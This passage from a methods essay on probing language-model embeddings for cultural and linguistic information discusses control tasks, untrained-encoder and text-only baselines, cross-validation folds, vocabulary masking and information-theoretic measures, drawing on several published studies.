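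Selectivity also changed which layer of ELMo looked best:

| Source of the word vectors | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's input vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can recognise individual words more easily there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its tag. Layer 2 is almost as accurate even though its probe can rely less on recognising words. It beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better, and that seems right, because selectivity only shows that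 layer 1's higher accuracy has another possible explanation.

Researchers still use the method. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies it to two open models and extends it to numerical targets, where the task is to memorise a random number assigned to each short word sequence.

### Why shuffled labels can't replace it for whole texts

The control task works because words recur. A probe that has memorised a tag for "bank" can reuse it in the test sentences. Whole sentences hardly ever recur, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to sentence-level properties.

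Shuffling the labels among the texts, the obvious substitute, does not measure the probe's capacity. The expected test accuracy is chance however powerful the probe is, because the label of a test text has no connection with anything the probe has seen. A probe that memorised all 216 shuffled nationalities in the training set would still be expected to get 27 of the 54 test texts right. Training accuracy does not measure capacity either, because it can always be perfect.

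The results fit this argument. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes distinguish three states of the evidence that a language model has received. With shuffled labels, their average accuracy is 33.2%, and it is 32.8% for both a model with 90 million parameters and one with 32 billion.

Some studies conclude more from a probe's score on random labels than it can support. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that combines many hidden states through attention predicts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe. The attention probe gets 28.2% with random labels, and *Reasoning Theater* concludes that it reads out information rather than doing extra computation. That may be true, but a probe that could work out the answers by itself would also score near chance on random labels, because there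 would be nothing to work out.

*To See or To Please* (2026) has a similar problem. Its probes detect with at least 99% accuracy whether a vision-language model received an image. The researchers tried to answer the objection that any two kinds of input might be trivially separable by randomly splitting 1,000 hidden states from the same kind of input into two halves. The probe's average accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6%. But the halves didn't differ systematically, so the objection stands. A better test would have used two kinds of input with some irrelevant difference.

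Shuffling the labels is still a useful check for errors. If some training texts end up in the test set with their labels, or if researchers pick the best of many layers by its score on the test texts, the shuffled score tends to rise above chance. Jackson and colleagues and Chelombitko and colleagues both report shuffled-label scores that can be used for this check. But shuffling can't detect a flaw that depends on the real labels. If the Japanese texts are longer than the Brazilian ones, for example, shuffling also breaks the link between length and label, so the shuffled score stays near chance.

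### What a control for whole texts would need

A control task for texts needs items that recur across texts, such as dishes, festivals or places in a culture dataset. Researchers could assign each item a random country and relabel every text to match. If sake is assigned Brazil, every text about sake is labelled Brazilian. Each text would need one main item, and the items would have to recur between training and test texts as often as they do with the real labels. The accuracy on unseen texts would then measure how well the probe can recognise an item and recall its arbitrary label. This control isn't needed if each item appears only in the training texts or only in the test texts, because memorising items then can't help the probe.

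*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts random-label controls from words to positions in a language model's chain of reasoning. It copies a hidden state from the chain into a run where the model answers directly, and uses a probe to predict from that state whether the answer will be right. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so the probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

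A control for culture could use topic instead of position. Suppose most of the food texts in a dataset are Mexican and most of the religion texts are Japanese. Shuffling the country labels within each topic preserves this pattern, so the control probe's accuracy would show how well a probe can predict country from topic alone. This control is probably more useful than random labels for dishes, because it measures a shortcut that the real probe could use.

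If the labels are shuffled so that a probe can learn only from position, the control probe should be exactly as accurate as guessing from position alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) confirms this by swapping whole label sequences between inputs. On one task, guessing from position alone is 24.2% accurate, the control probes average between 24.2% and 24.3%, and the real probes reach 100%.

### Control accuracy depends on the embeddings too

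Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which assigns random tags to words. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained probes on a control task using GPT-2, then reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values and trained the probes again. If control accuracy came from the probe alone, it should have stayed the same. It fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network probe.

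The objection is correct but less serious than it seems. A probe can recall a word's arbitrary label only if it can identify the word from its vector, so control accuracy has to depend on the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this dependence. Their untrained network even had a higher control accuracy than ELMo's trained layers, probably because it kept ELMo's input vectors and its random weights left the words easy to identify. Control accuracy therefore measures how much a particular probe can memorise from particular embeddings, which is what one needs to know to interpret that probe's score on them.

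Ranking probing methods by selectivity can mislead. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a prefix for the model's input instead of a separate classifier. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the reset GPT-2, the prefix reached 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the majority-class baseline of 12.6%, while the linear probe reached 38.8%, so by that test the prefix learned the least on its own. Pimentel and colleagues proposed altering the embeddings instead of the labels, but according to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

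### Untrained encoders

The reset GPT-2 is an example of an untrained-encoder baseline. Conneau and colleagues used one in 2018 for a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each dimension. Only the network was untrained, since its inputs were word vectors that had already been trained on other text. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers:

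| Property of the sentence | Majority class | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 87.8% |
| Main grammatical parts, in order | 5.0% | 63.1% | 68.8% | 80.5% |
| Whether one word was replaced | 50.0% | 50.3% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

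An encoder with random weights did slightly better on tense than the trained encoder, though the trained one scored well above the majority class. Training added nearly 12 points on the order of the main grammatical parts, but it made it much harder for a linear classifier to tell which words a sentence contains. On replaced words, the untrained encoder scored far above averaged word vectors, and Conneau and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible. This is a good reason to give the baseline the same architecture as the trained encoder.

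Random weights preserve so much information because each output is a random weighted sum of the inputs. With enough such sums, different texts remain distinguishable, and training the probe can find weights that undo much of the mixing.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, compared random encoders with two well-known trained ones on ten tasks such as sentiment and question type. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela randomised the word vectors as well, accuracy fell by another 5.4 points on average, so a large part of the useful information was in the word vectors.

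They also found that the baseline's size affects its accuracy. In classifying question types, a plain average of 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5%, and randomly expanding the vectors to 4,096 dimensions raised this to 88.8%. A fair baseline should therefore have as many dimensions as the embedding it is compared with.

Testing an untrained encoder can also reveal a flaw that shuffling the labels doesn't. Software often pads short sentences with zeros, so taking the largest value in each dimension gives zero wherever all the real values are negative. In a set of film reviews, Wieting and Kiela found that this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were positive. A probe could therefore partly predict sentiment from the zeros. An untrained encoder that processes the sentences in the same way gives the probe the same advantage, so the comparison shows that this advantage doesn't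 come from training.

The gap between trained and untrained encoders also depends on how much data the probe gets. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used neural-network probes to tag parts of speech. With all the training data, an untrained network scored only three points below the best language model. With 1% of the data, it scored about 74.5%, against 94.8% for the language model. Always choosing a word's most common tag would have scored 81.8%. They suggest that, with enough data, the probe identifies the neighbouring words and memorises which combinations go with which tags. Consistent with this, their probes identified neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from any trained one.

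A culture probe with about 200 training texts is closer to the 1% case. Few word combinations recur in so little data, so an untrained encoder may score poorly and be easy to beat. Researchers also have to decide whether to randomise the input word vectors. Trained word vectors place sake near sushi, so a probe trained with sushi labelled as Japanese may also classify sake correctly. With random vectors, sake is no closer to sushi than to tacos, so each word has to appear in the probe's training texts. If no dish or name appears in both the training and test texts, a baseline with random vectors may score close to chance while one with trained vectors scores higher. The difference between the two scores shows how much the trained word vectors contribute.

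Untrained baselines remain informative for recent models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in single dimensions of three language models. Versions with random weights score between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the trained versions score between 0.76 and 0.84. The study attributes the random models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every probe result against randomised networks. It reports that these tests remove some false discoveries and make many other effects much smaller.

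Training can improve a network without raising its probe score much. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to predict how drug-like a molecule is, and they did almost equally well on a trained network (0.586) and an untrained one (0.581). Only the trained network could generate good molecules, and the paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to what training had accomplished.

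### Random word vectors and spoken emphasis

A simpler baseline has no encoder. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) predicted which of three levels of stress an audiobook reader gives each word. They assigned every distinct word a fixed random vector and trained a recurrent network on the sequences of vectors, which reached 66.6% accuracy. The same classifier reached 67.8% on the hidden states of the language model Qwen3.8 27B, and the best linear probe on any language model reached 66.9%. Always guessing the most common level gives 48.0%. Compared with that figure alone, the two language-model results would look like strong evidence that the models encode information about speech.

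Most of this accuracy reflects how decodable the task is, since an ordinary classifier can get it from about two million labelled words without a language model. The text also limits how high any of these scores can go. Two people reading the same passage agreed on only 63.8% of the words, and a classifier that used the recordings reached 84.7%.

The language models may contribute something despite the near-tie, because the classifier on random vectors was a recurrent network, which can learn from word order and context by itself. That makes it an unfair baseline for a linear probe, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis base their claims on linear probes alone. For Qwen3.8 27B, a linear probe scored 62.9% on the input embeddings, which represent each word without its context, and 66.7% on the best layer. Giving each word its most common level scored 62.0%. The 3.8-point gain from the input embeddings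 to the best layer is better evidence of what the model adds than the full 66.7%. A culture study could make the same comparison by training one probe on the average of a model's input embeddings and another on the average of its hidden states.

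## What the wording alone gives away

A single word is often enough to tell which country a text is about. For *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write children's stories for 193 nationalities. Stories for every nationality had some version of the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by Timmy for America, Liwei for China or Arjun for India. The American child loved to play baseball, the Indian child cricket and the Canadian child hockey. A classifier that has learned which names and sports go with which country can label these stories by nationality without a language model. If a probe also labels them correctly, its accuracy may only mean that the embeddings preserve the words.

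Other clues are less obvious. The spelling "colour" suggests Britain rather than the United States, and even an unfamiliar surname is probably Finnish if it ends in "-inen". A text in its original script is easier to place, because Devanagari letters rule out Finland and Japan. Topic is also a clue when a dataset covers different subjects for different countries. All of these clues help identify where a text comes from, but they aren't evidence that the model has learned anything about culture.

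### Building a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline, which uses no embedding, measures how far such clues go. In the most common version, each text becomes a list with one number per word in the vocabulary, and rare words count for more:

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 216 training texts that all contain "the", that word gets a weight of log 1 = 0. If "sauna" occurs in four of them, each occurrence gets a weight of log 54, or about 4.0. This weighting is called TF-IDF, and software packages use slight variations of it. A logistic regression on these lists has the same form as a linear probe, but its input is weighted word counts instead of the embedding.

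A classifier trained on word counts can't use words that appear only in the test texts. Letter n-grams, which are runs of n letters, partly solve this. With n from 2 to 4, the name of the Finnish god Ukko gives Uk, kk, ko, Ukk, kko and Ukko. A classifier trained on the name of Domovyk, a Ukrainian house spirit, can identify the forest spirit Lisovyk as Ukrainian without having seen that name, because both names end in "ovyk".

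It helps to try several text-only baselines and keep the best, since a weak one makes the probe look better than it is. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a study of probes that detect harmful requests. The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, depending on the model. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, single words 0.679, words plus adjacent pairs 0.680, and runs of three to five letters 0.728. The probes therefore beat the length baseline by about 0.4, but the letter baseline by only 0.15 to 0.20.

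In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) also compares probes with the strongest of four baselines, two of which include facts about each question, such as its subject area. One probe that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer a question correctly beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points, and on obscure questions it fell 2.5 points short. A culture study could similarly give a baseline the topic, source and length of each text.

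Both classifiers should train and test on the same folds, so neither gets an easier set of test texts. The vocabulary and the rarity weights must come only from the training texts. The text classifier should also receive everything the model received, including any prompt. This last condition matters a great deal in one of the two culture studies below.

### Ten mythologies and 18 models

The mythology study by Chelombitko and colleagues has the most informative text-only baseline of the recent culture probes. Chance accuracy is 0.10, since each of the ten traditions supplies 27 of the 270 names. The researchers put each name into a sentence of the form "Ukko embodies the role of …", completed with a description of the role but never the name of the culture. They averaged the hidden states over the name's tokens, trained a probe at every layer of 18 open models, and reported each model's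 best layer. The best-layer accuracies range from 0.61 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.79.

The baseline is a classifier trained only on the letter n-grams of the names, with n from 2 to 4. It reached 0.596 on names in the Latin alphabet, so spelling alone is a strong clue. In the published list of names, for example, seven of the 27 Finnish entries end in "-inen", and four Ukrainian ones end in "-vyk". Nine of the Chinese entries also have an English explanation in brackets, such as "Stove God". If the prompts included these explanations, the formatting would give away the label.

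The same kind of classifier reached 0.804 on names in their native scripts, because the alphabet alone identifies several of the traditions. Chelombitko and colleagues therefore used romanised names for all their probes, so the fair baseline for the probes' mean of 0.79 is 0.596, the classifier's score on romanised names, rather than 0.804.

The choice of baseline changes how good a score of 0.79 looks. Guessing gets 27 of the 270 names right, the letter classifier 161, and the average probe about 212. The average probe beats guessing by 69 points, a normalised gain of 0.76, and the letter classifier by 19 points, a normalised gain of 0.47. Using spelling alone, the letter classifier gets 134 more names right than guessing does, nearly three quarters of the probe's advantage of 185, although the two needn't be right about the same names.

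Chelombitko and colleagues also refitted the letter classifier on the same folds as the probes, where it scored 0.604. The table uses that figure for five of the models, and the gains are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Probe | Gain over chance | Margin over letters (points) | Gain over letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.87 | 27.8 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.793 | 0.77 | 18.9 | 0.48 |
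| Gemma-4-31B | 0.689 | 0.65 | 8.5 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.652 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.615 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.03 |

All five probes look successful compared with chance. Llama-3.1-8B's probe makes 70% fewer errors than the letter classifier, but Gemma-4-E2B's makes almost as many. Gemma-4-E2B's probe classifies only three more of the 270 names correctly, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The 95% interval runs from 4 points below the letter classifier to 6 points above it. The other 17 models beat the letter classifier at the 5% level, 16 of them with p below 0.001.

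A model can answer mythology questions well even when its probe's margin is small. Gemma-4-31B's probe is among the weakest, yet the model picks the right name 95% of the time in a multiple-choice test. The Gemma probes may need more training data. Accuracy for all four Gemma models was still rising by six to eight points over the last quarter of the data, although Chelombitko and colleagues say that it levels off as the training set grows. Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 0.75 with only a quarter of its training names, well above the letter classifier's score with all of them.

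### How far the design favours the probe

Like Didenko and colleagues, Chelombitko and colleagues chose each model's best layer and reported its accuracy on the same folds they used to choose it. They had 16 to 64 layers to choose from in each model but tried only one letter classifier, and their significance tests don't correct for this difference. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, and warns that this makes the expected margin slightly positive even if the hidden states add nothing.

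An accuracy near 0.6 on 270 names has a standard error of about three points. If a model's layers were all equally good and amounted to five independent attempts, the best would score roughly 3.5 points above the average by chance. The real advantage is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers are so similar. It could still explain Gemma-4-E2B's 1.1-point margin, and it casts some doubt on Gemma-4-E4B's 4.8-point margin (p = 0.04), but it can't explain a margin of 28 points. Tsatsos avoids this inflation by choosing the layer using only each fold's training data.

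Names also repeat within cultures, with at least 48 of the 270 entries sharing a name with another entry from the same culture. The Finnish list includes Väinämöinen three times, as fire thief, culture hero and sage, and the death spirit Kalma three times. All three Väinämöinen entries have the same embedding, because the role comes after the name and hidden states take in only earlier text. Chelombitko and colleagues nevertheless write that the probe has to infer the culture from the name and the role. If one of these entries is in the training folds, the probe can label another by memorization.

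The letter classifier can also recognize names repeated across the training and test folds, and it probably benefits more than the probe does. An embedding model trained on text about Finnish mythology may help the probe place Väinämöinen even if the name is missing from the probe's training folds, while a letter classifier trained on 216 names has little other information to use. Keeping all copies of a name in the same fold would lower both scores, but I expect the probe's margin over the letter classifier to grow.

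Five names cause the opposite problem. Apollo, Deucalion, Orpheus, Prometheus and Semele fill the same roles in the Greek and Roman lists, so the two entries for each name have identical embeddings but different labels. No classifier can get both entries right, which limits the best possible score to 265 out of 270. The probe will often get both wrong, because when it is tested on the Roman Apollo, the training data usually contains the Greek one, and vice versa.

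Even if the probe beats the letter classifier, the margin doesn't show what kind of knowledge the probe is using. The language model was trained on millions of Finnish words, while the letter classifier was trained on about 20 Finnish names. The model may therefore encode that Turisas looks Finnish without encoding that he is a god of war. Researchers could check this by training the letter classifier on long lists of ordinary words and surnames from each language, or by testing the probe on everyday Finnish and Japanese surnames. If the probe labels those surnames as accurately as the gods' names, it is mostly detecting the language of a name, and the margin has little to do with mythology.

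### A text-only baseline below chance

In the nationality study by Jackson and colleagues, a probe distinguished introductions by British personas from those by Chinese personas with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968, against 0.499 with shuffled labels. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the words and word pairs of the same introductions scored 0.371, which is worse than guessing. They take the gap between the probe and the classifier as evidence that the hidden states contain information that the vocabulary lacks.

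The classifier got roughly 80 of 216 texts right, an accuracy of 0.371, where chance is 0.5. Reversing all its answers would have given 0.629. A score that low is unlikely to be luck, so something in the data probably pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer.

The most likely cause, inferred from the design, is that the folds separated texts from the same template. Each prompt template produced six introductions on the same topic, three British and three Chinese. Jackson and colleagues describe folds with balanced labels but mention no grouping by template, so texts from one template probably ended up in both the training and the test folds. When the classifier has to label a British text, two of the other five texts from that template are British and three are Chinese. If the classifier finds no signs of nationality, it can still learn that the topic's words occurred more often with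 the label "Chinese", and it will tend to give that answer. The reverse happens for a Chinese text.

Copying the label of a randomly chosen text from the same template would be right two times in five, or 40%, close to the observed 37.1%. Copying the most common label among all five would always be wrong. The Greek and Roman Apollos are an extreme case of the same effect, because the only related example has the other label.

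The results for the study's other attributes fit this explanation. The text classifier also scored below one half, at 0.417, when it predicted the persona's language of instruction, which seems to be balanced within templates too. When it predicted whether the persona was a postdoc or a student, it scored 0.676, close to the 0.667 it would get by always answering "postdoc", since four of the six personas are postdocs. The nationality score was 0.463 on the 54 held-out texts, or 25 correct, which chance alone could easily produce.

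A below-chance score shouldn't serve as the baseline. The probe's accuracy of 0.968 is 47 points above the majority-class baseline of 0.5, whereas subtracting the text classifier's 0.371 would give a margin of 60. The wording may still contain clues, because the templates could have pulled the classifier toward wrong answers and hidden a weak signal. Among the tokens that the probe weighted most heavily, "globalization" and "international" were typical of the Chinese personas and "supervisory" of the British ones. A text classifier with better folds might find some of these clues. The split templates probably didn't inflate the probe's own score, because they would have pushed it in the wrong direction too.

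### What generated tokens carry over from the prompt

A more serious problem is that the probe and the text classifier didn't have the same information. Jackson and colleagues averaged the hidden states of only the generated tokens, but those states can still carry information from the prompt, which describes the persona as British or Chinese. The probe may therefore be detecting that instruction, which the text classifier never received. If the text classifier had been given the prompt too, it could have gotten every label right from that one word.

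The study's other controls can't rule out that the probe is picking up nationality from the prompt. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the prompt as well as to the writing, so it can't separate the two. Testing the probe on a different family of templates doesn't help either, since the persona appears in every family. The finished introductions showed no significant differences in sentence structure or in the use of hedges, passives and similar features, which would make sense if the nationality signal came mostly from the prompt and hardly affected the writing.

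Researchers could run a simple test by giving the finished introductions back to the model without the persona and training a new probe on those hidden states. If accuracy stayed near 0.968, the text would have to contain the difference. If it fell to 0.5, the original probe would have been relying on the prompt. They could also use personas that differ in something irrelevant to academic writing, such as the colour of a name badge. If a probe could identify the badge colour as accurately as nationality, high accuracy on nationality would not show that the writing was culturally distinct. The mythology study doesn't have this problem, because its sentences never mention the culture and nothing comes before the name.

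### Keeping related texts in the same fold

Assigning each group of related texts to a single fold would keep templates from being split. With 45 templates and five folds, each fold would get nine templates, or 54 texts, and the labels would stay balanced because every template has three texts with each label. The classifier could no longer use a test text's topic to match it to the labels of training texts from the same template. For the mythology names, a group would be all the entries with the same name, including the Greek and Roman pairs.

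Tsatsos shows how this works with harmful requests. The dataset pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Its 450 prompts form eight groups, each kept together with its contrasting prompts. The probe trains on seven groups and is scored on the eighth. It beat the best text classifier in all eight folds for all four base models. However, grouping reduces the number of independent tests. The training sets also overlap heavily, so Tsatsos warns that the confidence intervals are too narrow.

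Jackson and colleagues ran one test in which no template appeared in both the training and test data. They trained the probe on one of three template families and tested it on another. Five of the six combinations scored above 0.844, but a probe trained on the basic templates and tested on the theoretical ones scored only 0.589. So most of the signal doesn't depend on particular templates, though it may still come from the prompt.

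Texts from the same source, like texts from the same template, should all be in the same fold. If the Finnish texts come from two websites and each site's texts are spread across folds, the probe can score well by learning the sites' styles instead of anything Finnish. When each country has only one source, no split can separate the effect of the source from that of the country, and the researchers have to collect data from more sources.

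### Masking cultural vocabulary

Another approach is to remove the words that give the label away. Bhatt and colleagues tested how many words must be removed. They generated more than 120,000 stories on 125 topics with each of five models, and fine-tuned a separate language model, mmBERT, to identify the nationality from a story. mmBERT is a much more powerful classifier than a linear probe. On stories by GPT-4o mini, its F1 score was 0.968, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.

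To find the revealing words, they scored each word's association with each nationality using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] / −log p(w, c)

Here p(w, c) is the probability that word w and nationality c occur together, and p(w) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they occur only together. Bhatt and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring words, 1% of the vocabulary at a time. Masking the top 11% reduced the classifier to random guessing for GPT-4o mini, and the figure was between 9% and 17% for all five models. Masking the same number of random words lowered the classifier's score more slowly, so the drop isn't just due to having less text.

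The result shows that this classifier depended on a small part of the vocabulary. It doesn't rule out other traces of nationality in the masked stories, because the classifier was trained on unmasked stories and couldn't learn weaker clues. Some clues do seem to remain. GPT-4o mini's masked stories for the same nationality still shared more four-word sequences than those for different nationalities (average overlap 0.0247 against 0.0206). Bhatt and colleagues also conclude that some signal is left.

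A probing study that uses masking should train a new probe and a new text classifier on the masked texts. It should also mask the same list of words in every text. In the story study, each story lost the words associated with its own nationality, so the masked words depended on the label. A newly trained classifier could predict nationality from which words were missing, for example if "cricket" were missing from the Indian stories but still present in the others.

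If masking food, festivals and names reduces the text classifier to chance but not the probe, the embeddings contain information beyond the obvious vocabulary. If the probe falls to chance, the result is harder to interpret, because these words are part of culture and masking them may remove much of what the researchers wanted to study. Removing only the countries' names, as in the 22-country study, is milder but leaves words such as "sushi" and "samosas" in the text.

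### Testing on another corpus

Grouping and masking only help with clues that the researchers have thought of. Testing the probe on texts collected by others for another purpose can reveal clues they missed. Published culture probes offer little evidence of this kind, but *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* provides a clear warning from language learning. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) predicted learners' proficiency, from beginner to advanced, from 6,049 texts in nine corpora and seven languages. They used seven dedicated embedding models and five kinds of probe, both linear and nonlinear. Their baseline classifier received only the text's length and its average sentence and word lengths.

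They measured agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The table compares two ways of testing:

| Test texts | Average probe | Surface baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same nine corpora as the training texts | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a corpus left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

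On a new corpus, the average probe lost about a third of its score and more than two thirds of its margin. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the individual corpora, such as language, topic and type of task. This is plausible because the corpora differ in their mix of levels. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 texts are at two lower levels, while 487 of the 488 texts in one English corpus are at intermediate level or above. A probe that detects Italian can therefore rule out the advanced levels without measuring how well a text is written.

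The drop doesn't prove that the embeddings lack information about proficiency. Five of the seven languages appear in only one corpus, so leaving out that corpus also means testing the probe on a language it never trained on. The corpora also used different rating methods, and some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between raters. A culture probe would have similar problems if one dataset labelled texts by the author's nationality and another by the country the text describes.

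Tsatsos found a similar but less uniform decline. On a new set of prompts, many of which sounded harmful but weren't, the probes' margins over the text classifier ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on the original data. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Similarly, a culture probe that relies on stereotypical words would label a story about a sushi restaurant in São Paulo as Japanese.

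In both studies, the text-only baseline also lost accuracy on the new data, though less than the probes did. Researchers who test a culture probe on a second corpus should therefore test the baseline there too, because the probe's score alone can't show whether the probe still beats the baseline.

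## Information that is present and information a linear classifier can use

A classifier trained on words or letters uses only some of the clues in a text. A reader who knew every dish, surname and festival in the world would find more, and could learn nothing further about the label from any embedding of the text. Information theory expresses this limit using mutual information.

It starts from uncertainty, measured in bits. Someone who has to guess between two equally common nationalities faces 1 bit of uncertainty, and with 22 equally common countries it is log₂ 22, or 4.46 bits. This is the entropy of the labels, H(Y). The conditional entropy H(Y|E) is the average uncertainty that remains after an ideal reader has seen the embedding E, and mutual information is the difference:

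I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E)

If a statement about tea fits six of the 22 countries equally well, it leaves log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty, so it has provided 1.87 bits.

### An encoder can't add information

The model computes the embedding from the text X, so whatever the embedding reveals about the label, the text already revealed. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(E;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

World knowledge learned in training doesn't let a model's embedding carry more information about a cultural attribute than the text X does. The model may have learned that Turisas is a Finnish god, but an ideal reader of the text would know that too. X must include everything in the model's input, such as the persona descriptions in the prompts of Jackson and colleagues.

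If an encoder gives every text a different vector, the vector E contains as much information about a label Y as the text X does, so I(E;Y) = I(X;Y). This is because processing can't add information, whether it turns the text into a vector or, in principle, looks up which text produced the vector. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, Google's language model from 2018, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that no two sentences share a vector, because a coincidence among so many possible vectors is extremely unlikely.

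Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved something similar in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for language models that read from left to right. If the initial weights are random and training uses ordinary gradient descent, different texts get different hidden states at the last token with probability one. They also compared 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same state. The proof treats hidden states as exact numbers, but computers have to round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no identical states when rounding to 8 bits and a small number when rounding to 4.

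The proof covers the last token's hidden state, but averaging token vectors can lose information. "Finland beat Japan" and "Japan beat Finland" have the same average input embedding, so you can't tell from it who won. Dedicated sentence embeddings seem to keep much of the wording, at least for short texts. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from commercial embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. A better reconstruction model might have recovered more, so the failures don't prove that the rest was lost.

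### Why a probe isn't a test of presence

If the text determines the label, so does any embedding that gives different texts different vectors. Asking whether the embedding contains culture is then nearly trivial, because the answer is yes whenever the text does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for grammar in embeddings makes no sense if information is defined as mutual information. Mutual information can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one either, because the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also holds for random weights.

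The distinction between present and usable information matters for the idea of representational flattening, in which a model's vectors fail to separate Finnish gods from Greek ones. Strictly speaking, a model that gives Ukko and Zeus different vectors has kept them apart, so the claim is only interesting if it means that the difference is hard to extract. In *Excess Separability*, a study of probes for detecting whether a model has trained on test questions, Braun (2026) similarly says that a failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the model.

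Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should probe with the best classifier they can find. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new texts, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Y|E), so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, which removes the usual reason for preferring a linear one.

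Pimentel and colleagues' own results show how hard it is to measure the total information in a set of vectors. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, on part-of-speech tagging in 11 languages. BERT's vectors identify the word and also reflect its context, so they must contain at least as much information. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, which seems right. If so, the estimates depend on how easily a classifier can learn from the vectors, which is different from how much information the vectors contain.

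They agreed that future work should define ease of extraction. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell proposed a measure of information for a learner with limited data. This measure does not obey the data-processing inequality.

### Usable information

An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original message, but it's no help to a reader who can't break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that limits what the reader can do. The reader may use only classifiers from a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|E) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any classifier in V can achieve with the embedding, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve while ignoring the embedding.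 Usable information is the difference:

I_V(E→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E)

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, H_V(Y|E) is the lowest cross-entropy a linear probe can reach. Researchers can estimate it by training a probe and computing the probe's cross-entropy on unseen texts. For the hand-worked probe on Mexican and Japanese texts, the cross-entropy on the four test texts averages 0.65 bits. Guessing gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the estimated usable information is 0.35 bits.

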